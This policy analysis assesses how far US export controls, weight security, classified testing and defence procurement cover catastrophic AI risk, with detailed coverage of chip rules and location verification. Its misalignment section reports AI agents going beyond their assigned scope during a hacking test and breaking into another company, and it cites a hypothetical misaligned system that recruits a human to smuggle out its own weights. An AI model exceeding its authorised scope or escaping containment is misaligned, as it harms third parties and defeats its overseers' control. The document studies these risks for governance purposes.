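# How far national-security AI tools cover catastrophic risk

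## What catastrophic-risk governance has to do, and the four security tools

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI contributes to mass death, lasting loss of human control, or harm of comparable scale. Discussion centres on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States, build these models. Federal policy towards these developers has relied largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing powers, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

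Besides the voluntary arrangements, there are four national-security tools: export controls on computer chips, protection of trained models against theft, classified testing, and the rules under which defence and intelligence agencies buy AI. Their main purpose is to keep the country ahead of its adversaries and safe from them. Catastrophic-risk governance is broader, and consists of rules and institutions designed to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, whoever or whatever causes it. Judging how much of that risk the security tools already cover requires distinguishing several ways a catastrophe could happen.

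### Five routes to catastrophe

Researchers classify AI risks in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four: malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which surveys such schemes, rightly calls them "fairly subjective", so it makes sense to choose one that suits the purpose. For judging a government's tools, the useful distinction is whose conduct a rule would have to change, and on that basis five routes to catastrophe need separate treatment.

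Misuse is the harm people do when they use an AI system for a destructive purpose. In 2022 researchers took a system for designing new medicines and altered it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours. A list of molecules is not a weapon, but it would have been useful to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in a gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes among its catastrophes a group that gains control of a very advanced system and uses it for world domination. Such a group could be inside a company or a government.

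A hostile state may steal a model. For example, its intelligence service could bribe an engineer to hand over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues classify theft as an organisational failing at the developer. That is reasonable but incomplete, because the harm afterwards depends on what the thief wants, and American law has little power over the thief. Stolen weights also share three properties that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes to openly published weights: nobody can recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the model can run where no one is monitoring it.

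Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend or authorise. In 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned scope during a test of hacking skill and broke into the company Hugging Face. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite this incident in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an example of systems bypassing containment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use a narrower definition, in which a misaligned system *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent. They concede that their notion of knowing is very expansive. Under the broader definition, an official doesn't have to decide what the system knew, and only has to compare what it did with what anyone had authorised. The broader definition still excludes plain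 mistakes. In one of the DeepMind paper's examples, an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. This counts as an accident because running current through the line was the agent's job.

Experts disagree about how near the danger from misalignment is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. But its evidence dates from before December 2025, and so from before the Hugging Face breach. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's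 human extinction warning* (2026). One breach and one expert's change of mind do not settle how near the danger is, but they make the report's conclusion a poor reason for leaving misalignment out of policy.

A domestic developer can cause a catastrophe through recklessness or accident, without the developer or its AI intending harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that publishes a model with biological skills, hoping to speed up medicine, and gives a weapon-maker the skills he lacked. Because any one team can do this alone, the outcome for everyone depends on the least cautious team.

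Another risk is a race between states. Suppose two governments each expect automated AI research to give the other a decisive military lead. Each shortens its safety tests to keep up, and neither dares to stop alone. Chan and colleagues add that fear of such a lead could push a rival into threatening or taking pre-emptive action. The DeepMind paper calls this a structural risk, meaning that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have been enough to prevent it.

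Real cases will involve more than one route. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help smuggle out its own weights. Progress on one route can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning systems with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that does what people tell it to do will also obey malicious people. A government that worries only about misuse may therefore see alignment as someone else's problem, or even welcome a solution to it without noticing its effect on misuse risk.

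### What governance would have to do

Chan and colleagues, who include university researchers and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed policy measures for a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Most of the measures would be useful well beyond that scenario. Combined with propensity testing, which their list covers only indirectly, the measures give seven functions of catastrophic-risk governance.

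1. Knowing who trains what. Much of the relevant information exists only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues want standardised reports to governments and outside auditors.
2. Measuring capability, meaning what a model can do when testers make it try. Developers set a score on a suite of dangerous tasks above which they must add safeguards.
3. Measuring propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for the harmful act. This is the harder measurement, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.
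4. Containing systems, for instance on networks with no outside connection, so that thieves cannot get the weights out and the system cannot get itself out.
5. Having authority to stop a developer, whether by attaching conditions to further development or by pausing particular workloads in a data centre.
6. Responding to incidents, which takes a duty to report them and a procedure that data-centre operators and companies have agreed in advance.
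7. Verifying agreements between states, so that a government can slow down without having to take its rival's word.

The routes depend on these functions to different degrees. Defending against misuse relies mostly on capability tests and containment, and defending against theft relies almost entirely on containment. Misalignment calls for propensity tests and a different kind of containment, because controls that keep outsiders out do not detect a threat from a system already running inside. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. The government can stop a reckless domestic developer only if it knows what the company is doing and has the power to intervene. Managing the race requires verification, because each participant fears being the only one to hold back.

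The power to stop a developer can also be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers could slow research at every company except one it favours. So an institution can perform all seven functions and still increase the risk of misuse by those who run it.

### The four tools, and when each one acts

Chip export controls bind companies that sell or ship advanced processors abroad, and they apply mainly at the moment of sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, requires a licence to send specified chips to specified destinations. A rule of November 2026 extends this requirement to chips for foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

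Protecting model weights involves a developer's own servers and staff for as long as the weights are stored. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed security agencies to partner with "willing" companies, but companies that decline have no obligations under this offer. The partnerships may include help with vetting personnel, sharing threat intelligence and securing data centres.

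Classified testing takes place shortly before release. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model with advanced hacking ability before other trusted partners receive it.

Defence procurement rules bind companies that want to sell to the military or the intelligence agencies, both at purchase and throughout the contract. NSPM-11 requires those agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also requires them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

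All four tools apply when something crosses a boundary: a chip leaves the country, weights leave the building, a model reaches outside users, or a product enters a government network. None applies automatically when a company begins a training run or gives a new model to its own staff to use (internal deployment). Yet Chan and colleagues point out that systems that automate AI research are first used inside companies, and that a great deal of automation could happen before anyone outside could see it.

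### Partial substitutes and the coverage grid

A partial substitute is a measure adopted for another purpose that also achieves some of what catastrophic-risk governance would achieve. For example, if a legislature taxes petrol to pay for roads, driving becomes more expensive, so people burn less fuel and emissions fall. But because the tax was designed to fund roads, it doesn't reduce emissions from coal plants or cement works. The climate benefit is also fragile. Once electric cars reduce the tax's revenue, the legislature may replace it with a charge per mile, which funds the roads just as well but unintentionally removes the climate benefit.

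Covering a risk by design therefore differs from covering it by accident. Coverage by design means somebody has a duty concerning the risk itself and must answer for it if the protection lapses. Accidental coverage lasts only while it serves the other purpose. A chip control that slows a rival's armed forces may also delay a dangerous training run in the rival's country, but officials who trade the control away in a tariff negotiation don't have to consider the training run. Coverage by design can still be narrow. A purchasing rule that demands controllable systems deliberately addresses misalignment, but only in the systems an agency buys.

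The grid pairs each of the five routes with each of the four tools. Each entry must record whether the tool covers the route by design, by accident or not at all, and whether that coverage binds those unwilling to cooperate.

| Route to catastrophe | Chip export controls | Protection of weights | Classified testing | Defence procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | open | open | open | open |
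| Theft by a hostile state | open | open | open | open |
| Misalignment | open | open | open | open |
| Recklessness or accident at a domestic developer | open | open | open | open |
| A race between states | open | open | open | open |

### The claim under test, and the case against it

Critics of relying on these tools expect them to cover the top two rows and leave the rest mostly empty. They think the tools address misuse and theft by adversaries but leave misaligned systems, domestic developers and international coordination largely uncovered. Official language gives this view some support. One aim of Executive Order 14409 is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and the Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as defending them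 from cyberattack.

But stated purposes are weak evidence about effects, and the stated purposes here are mixed. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists rogue behaviour by advanced models among the developments that led the administration to issue its two June 2026 directives. NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what a safety researcher would ask for. The strong form of the claim would be false if any of the four tools let the government both find a misaligned system inside an American company that sells nothing to the Pentagon and shut it down against the company's wishes.

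The main opposing view agrees that the tools come from the security world and holds that they should, because only security institutions have the skill, secrecy and authority to handle this technology. On this view, people who break into networks for a living can best judge whether a model can do it, and a test that reveals how to disable a power grid cannot be made public. The government has also already used its authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump chose Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy, which fits the same outlook. Clayton's own argument was about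 rivals. He told the Wall Street Journal that "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries," according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

Each part of this case is weaker than it looks. Skill at hacking qualifies an agency to measure capability, but it is little evidence that the agency can measure propensity. Secrecy protects dangerous findings but also gathers them in one place, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems full of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The White House expressly ruled out reading its order's testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. *Against racing to AGI* identifies a further problem with Clayton's argument about coming first: how hard a rival races depends partly on one's own actions, so a policy of staying ahead can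 add to the danger it is meant to reduce.

The word "only" is the hardest part to defend. For outside supervision of AI companies, Chan and colleagues look to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which posts resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. Both are civilian bodies that handle confidential information and have legal power over the firms they supervise. Clayton chaired another civilian regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, from 2017 to 2020, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Security agencies do have a clear advantage in that they already employ people with the clearances and hacking experience, whereas a new civilian regulator would have to recruit them while the models kept improving.

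## Chip export controls: how they work and which risks they reduce

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of processing capacity, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips. Two of the main chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American, so the US government can use export controls to limit who can build large AI systems abroad. Unlike classified testing, these controls are compulsory, and a company that ships a controlled chip without the necessary licence breaks the law.

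The government justifies the controls mainly on military grounds. When BIS extended them in November 2026, it warned that advanced compute could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, help attackers strike critical infrastructure and disrupt the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The first two dangers are forms of catastrophic misuse, so the controls deliberately address part of the misuse risk, while any effect they have on the risks from misaligned systems or reckless developers is a by-product.

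### One order through the system

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors for a data centre in Shanghai. The exporter first has to classify the product. On the BIS list of controlled goods, advanced chips carry the number 3A090 and computers containing them 4A090. The classification depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

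Next the exporter checks the destination and the customer. Advanced chips need a licence if they are bound for Macau or for any country in Country Group D:5, a list of some two dozen countries, including China, that are under American arms embargoes. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of those places. An exporter therefore needs a licence to ship the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

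The exporter then applies for the licence, and BIS normally starts from a presumption of denial. But under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on exports from the United States to users in China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily. According to figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919, and Nvidia's newer B200 does not, with a TPP of about 36,000.

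To get this treatment, the exporter must certify that it meets a series of conditions, several of which protect American chip buyers. The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the American market, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. For security, the buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and the exporter must list those with ties to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States to confirm that they are no more powerful than the application says. None of these conditions requires the buyer to test its own models for dangerous behaviour.

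The test also brings the chips into the United States, where a 25% import tariff applies to chips with roughly the specifications of the H200 and MI325X unless they are staying in the country. Mondaq (2026) connects the tariff to President Trump's statement in December 2025 that a quarter of the value of H200 sales to China would go to the United States. The government therefore earns money from sales that its export controls are meant to restrict.

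After delivery, BIS can check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. If a buyer passes the chips on, BIS can add that buyer to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods.

### How the policy changed from 2022 to 2026

The first controls of this kind, introduced in October 2022, restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment for China to hold back its military and surveillance capabilities (Mondaq, *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, 2022). One test was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, but a designer could lower that speed without reducing processing power. A year later, BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale through third countries (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An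 Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips exported anywhere in the world. The rule would have given close allies almost free access, countries under arms embargoes no access, and a middle group that included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates national quotas. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the rationing system the Allies used in the First World War. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

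This decision led some exporters to conclude that they could now sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries without a licence, although the older rule on headquarters remained in force. BIS did not correct them until the end of May 2026. Chinese firms had probably bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way by then, but that number is one anonymous source's guess, quoted by the South China Morning Post and summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026). The episode shows that a partial substitute can lapse without anyone deciding that the risk has gone away.

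The Diffusion Rule would also have helped govern catastrophic risk in a way its replacement does not. Through its worldwide licence requirement, US officials would have learned about large new clusters in friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Since 2025 the policy has again focused on the customer's nationality, so a large cluster in India with no Chinese customers attracts little attention, however its owner uses it.

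### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that gives up on buying chips could instead rent time on someone else's in Malaysia. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Southeast Asian countries then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was a response to this trade.

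Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Sites that pool their resources count as one data centre, even if they are linked only digitally. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the limit also covers intermediaries, such as a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers above the limit after the sale, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its approval.

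Much depends on what an exporter knows. The exporter has to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if they generate nothing new.

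A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the first five countries, recipients with American headquarters need no licence, but their suppliers must tell BIS every month what they shipped, how much and to whom. BIS therefore learns where American companies are placing chips in those countries, but nothing about the models they train there.

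It takes 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, to exceed the 12 million limit. National Law Review estimates that it would take fewer newer-generation chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Training runs never sustain a chip's peak speed for long. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or roughly 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and this cluster would need almost 13 months to reach that threshold. Training in 8-bit numbers could cut the time by up to half, because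 TPP counts two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation.

The limit makes it slow to train a very large model from scratch on rented chips, but leaves plenty of computing power for experiments or for adapting an existing model. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, though this would help less with a single large training run because sites that share a workload count as linked.

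The November rule has two larger weaknesses. It does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Diffusion Rule, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google. The November rule does not require a licence if such a company rents chips in Virginia. The rule may also lack a sound legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and the bill has not become law.

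Congress may settle that question in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the final text, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). The package still had to pass Congress. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against remote access to overseas data centres. It would also block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had described an earlier draft as a permanent ban. The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.

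### Do the controls reduce Chinese compute?

Chinese companies seem to want what the controls restrict, because they bought chips through subsidiaries and rented capacity abroad, both of which are less convenient than a data centre at home. Patel estimated that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and he attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. But these workarounds also show that determined buyers found substitutes. It is therefore more certain that the controls made compute more expensive and harder to get than that they reduced the amount these companies obtained.

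Outright smuggling is harder to measure. Senator Mike Rounds's office says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rounds was promoting his own bill to reward whistleblowers, so he had a reason to stress the problem. Assuming a price of $30,000 a chip, his minimum of $800 million would buy about 27,000 chips, far fewer than the guess of hundreds of thousands sold openly to subsidiaries. If both figures are roughly right, gaps in the rules have let through more chips than smuggling has.

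The fiscal 2026 budget set aside at least $10 million for enforcing the chip restrictions, a little over 1% of the value of the smuggling that Rounds describes. Political access may also affect enforcement. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then reportedly went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal.

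Licensing decisions could outweigh all of this. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent. If Tencent's were all H200s, they would come to almost 200 times the limit for remote access, and on the same assumptions as before they could perform about 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 sales to China. Still, for a time the United States allowed Tencent to buy 150,000 chips while preparing to restrict a Chinese company's access to 758 of them in Malaysia, and it is hard to justify both decisions on any one view of catastrophic risk.

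### From fewer chips to lower risk

The safety argument for chip controls is that they limit foreign developers' access to compute, so fewer of them can train the most dangerous models. This would extend the leading country's lead and give its developers more time to make their systems safe.

The first step has some value even if the others fail. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is 9.6%, compared with 4.9% if there are five developers. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the controls do not change how anyone behaves. A developer that has fallen behind may skip safety tests to catch up, so fewer developers could still mean more risk.

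People dispute whether the controls reduce the number of capable developers. Critics object that China can make its own chips. Supporters reply that advanced chips require advanced equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict. They can add that the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made in foreign factories. This reply is good for the next few years but weaker after that. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns onto silicon, still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators also softened the Match Act so that such companies can service restricted machines with permission. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market by keeping American chips out.

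Another objection is that the controls do little to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that does this needs fewer chips than one that starts from nothing. The November rule could make it harder for a foreign data centre to host a model for Chinese customers, but it does not apply to a model on servers in Texas. Supporters can fairly reply that a developer using distillation has to wait for a stronger model to copy and needs compute to run the result, so distillation shortens the lead but does not end it.

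Efficiency gains are the most serious of these objections because they weaken any fixed limit. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then in three years the 758-chip cluster will be as useful as about 6,000 chips are today. Supporters say the leader benefits from the same methods, so the gap stays open. That answer may be enough for military competition, where what matters is who is ahead, but it doesn't work for misuse. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether or not a better model exists elsewhere, so the controls can only delay misuse.

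The delay that export controls cause depends on how much they cut a rival's effective compute, which counts both chips and better methods, and on how fast that compute is growing. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year and the controls cut it by a constant factor of *k*, the rival reaches any given capability log *k* / log *g* years later. For example, if effective compute grows fourfold a year and the controls cut it to a tenth, the delay is about 20 months. Smuggling that doubles the rival's supply would shorten the delay by six months. If AI systems sped up research so much that effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, the original cut would delay the rival by only six months, at the point when developers most needed time to be careful.

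The observed lag, meaning the months that pass before Chinese models match the best American scores, is not a reliable check on this. It also reflects money, talent and distillation, and it arose while Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad. A long lag could therefore have causes other than the controls, and even a short one would leave open what the controls could do if BIS enforced them fully. For misuse, the important gap is between the frontier and the best model whose weights are public, because a group that could never train a model can download that one and may need far fewer than 758 chips to adapt it.

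The last step, from a lead to safety, is the weakest. A lead can help, since a developer a year ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still be first, which a developer two weeks ahead cannot do. But the developer closest behind an American company is often another American company. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, noted in the same ChinaTalk discussion that most of the largest AI systems were in the United States, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among their owners. Keeping chips from Tencent does not reduce the pressure these companies put on one another.

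The rules don't require anyone to use the lead for safety either. The stated purpose of the January 2026 rule is to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions give American customers priority for chips, which helps domestic developers go faster. Some developers will probably use the lead for careful testing, but the export controls give the government no way to require it. A rival that sees the lead growing may also race harder, as *Against racing to AGI* warns, which would use up some of the time the controls had gained.

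### Stolen models and American developers

The controls offer some accidental protection against theft, because a state that steals a model's weights needs chips to run them. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a chip shortage limits how widely the state can use the model more than whether it can run the model at all. The 758 H100s at the remote limit would fill about 95 servers of eight chips each. If the stolen model fits on one server, the state could run about 95 copies without smuggling any chips.

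For misalignment, similarly, export controls can at most delay a dangerous training run in China until the developer finds enough chips or Washington allows their sale. The controls have no effect on a system in an American company's own data centre in the United States. The company can install 100,000 of the same chips in Texas without a BIS licence and use them to train any model.

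## Using export-control machinery to oversee domestic AI training

American companies that sell advanced chips abroad increasingly have to find out who is buying them, where they are going and who will use them remotely. Applying this export-control machinery to American developers looks like an easy way to learn who is training what, the first function of catastrophic-risk governance. The machinery has five parts, some in use and some only proposed.

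| Part | Data it yields | Who holds the data | What a domestic overseer would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Buyer, delivery address, type and number of chips | Chip designers and distributors | Who owns enough chips for a large training run |
| Cloud customer checks | Customer's identity and owners, chips rented, hours used | Cloud providers | Who is renting enough chips, and for how long |
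| Location verification | A chip's greatest possible distance from a known server | Whoever runs the servers | That the chips are where the owner says they are |
| Attestation of identity | Proof that a chip is genuine and its built-in software is unaltered | Chip designers and data-centre operators | How many real chips a cluster contains |
| Hardware that reports or limits workloads | Amount of computation, and possibly a fingerprint of the model | Operators, until an inspector asks | Whether a training run matches what the developer declared |

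### Sales records and cloud accounts

Chip companies already keep most of the records that a domestic registry would need. According to EMSNow's *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion*, which gives the industry's view, these companies audit their distributors' data on customers, locations, stock and items sold. Because few companies design advanced chips, an overseer could collect most of this data from them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives this concentration as one reason why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold.

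A registry of sales would miss many of Google's AI chips, which the company designs itself and installs in its own data centres without selling them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks these chips across all its sites to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. An overseer would therefore need reports of installations as well as sales. Those reports would show who could carry out a large training run, but not whether anyone was doing so.

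Cloud providers know more, because they see chips in use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers keep records for the government and verify what their customers do, much as banks report suspicious transactions. A provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. It usually cannot read the customer's code, but the pattern of activity helps it distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model.

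The November 2026 rule already makes exporters obtain customer checks from foreign data centres. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Extending these duties to American customers would be technically simple, but the checks work best when provider and customer are separate companies with separate interests. Google trains models in its own data centres and xAI built its own cluster in Memphis, where no separate provider can check the training. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to developers in which they hold large stakes, so a report that slowed a customer could reduce the value of the provider's investment.

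Energy reporting will soon provide a rough cross-check from outside export control. A new permitting law requires data centres to report their energy use to the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistical agency, according to Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*. President Trump signed the law on 3 December 2026. Energy use indicates roughly how large a cluster is and how heavily it is used, regardless of who made the chips.

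### Locating a chip by signal delay

Suppose an exporter has shipped a chip to Johor, in southern Malaysia. A computer at a known address in Singapore, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, and raise the limit to 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

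A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot speed it up, as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out. Interference therefore enlarges the circle of possible locations and attracts attention. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's key and copied it into a device near the server. Using several servers can narrow the location, but only to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

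Location checks are cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the higher figure would buy only about 420 H100s at $30,000 each. However, signal checks cannot follow chips that are switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, and CSET recommends adding a small number of physical inspections.

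For domestic oversight, location verification is the least useful of the five parts. An official who wants to know what a U.S. company is training seldom doubts that its chips are in the country. Verification relies on how long a chip takes to reply, which is the same whether the chip is being used to design a toxin, recommend films or do nothing. The Atlantic Council, which supports compulsory tracking, accepts that location alone does not show how a chip is being used and wants BIS to examine ownership and cloud access too.

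### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, as Representative Bill Huizenga offered it in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require some means of verifying that each advanced data-centre chip sent abroad had not been diverted to a country under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department could accept periodic site audits, statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, signal-delay checks, or another method that gives significant confidence. After enactment, the department would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final, after which the requirement would apply.

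The Chip Security Act's terms leave the department a lot of discretion. The department could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the first version of the bill allowed only 180 days before the requirement took effect. Rehman also objects to "periodic" audits, because a buyer who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

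Commerce could also keep a registry of every exported chip's location and current user, and require the companies that design, make, sell or ship the chips to supply the information. But under its text, the Act cannot be read as directing Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States. The registry could therefore include small clusters abroad but omit the world's largest, which are in the United States.

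In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its estimate for an earlier version, the Congressional Budget Office expects the work to need ten additional staff and $12 million up to 2031. This may be enough to write rules and process licences, but it looks small for the job the Atlantic Council describes, in which BIS would monitor millions of data points a day and investigate suspicious ones.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, and Eastland reports that it changed little during negotiations over the defence authorisation act. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which still needed a vote.

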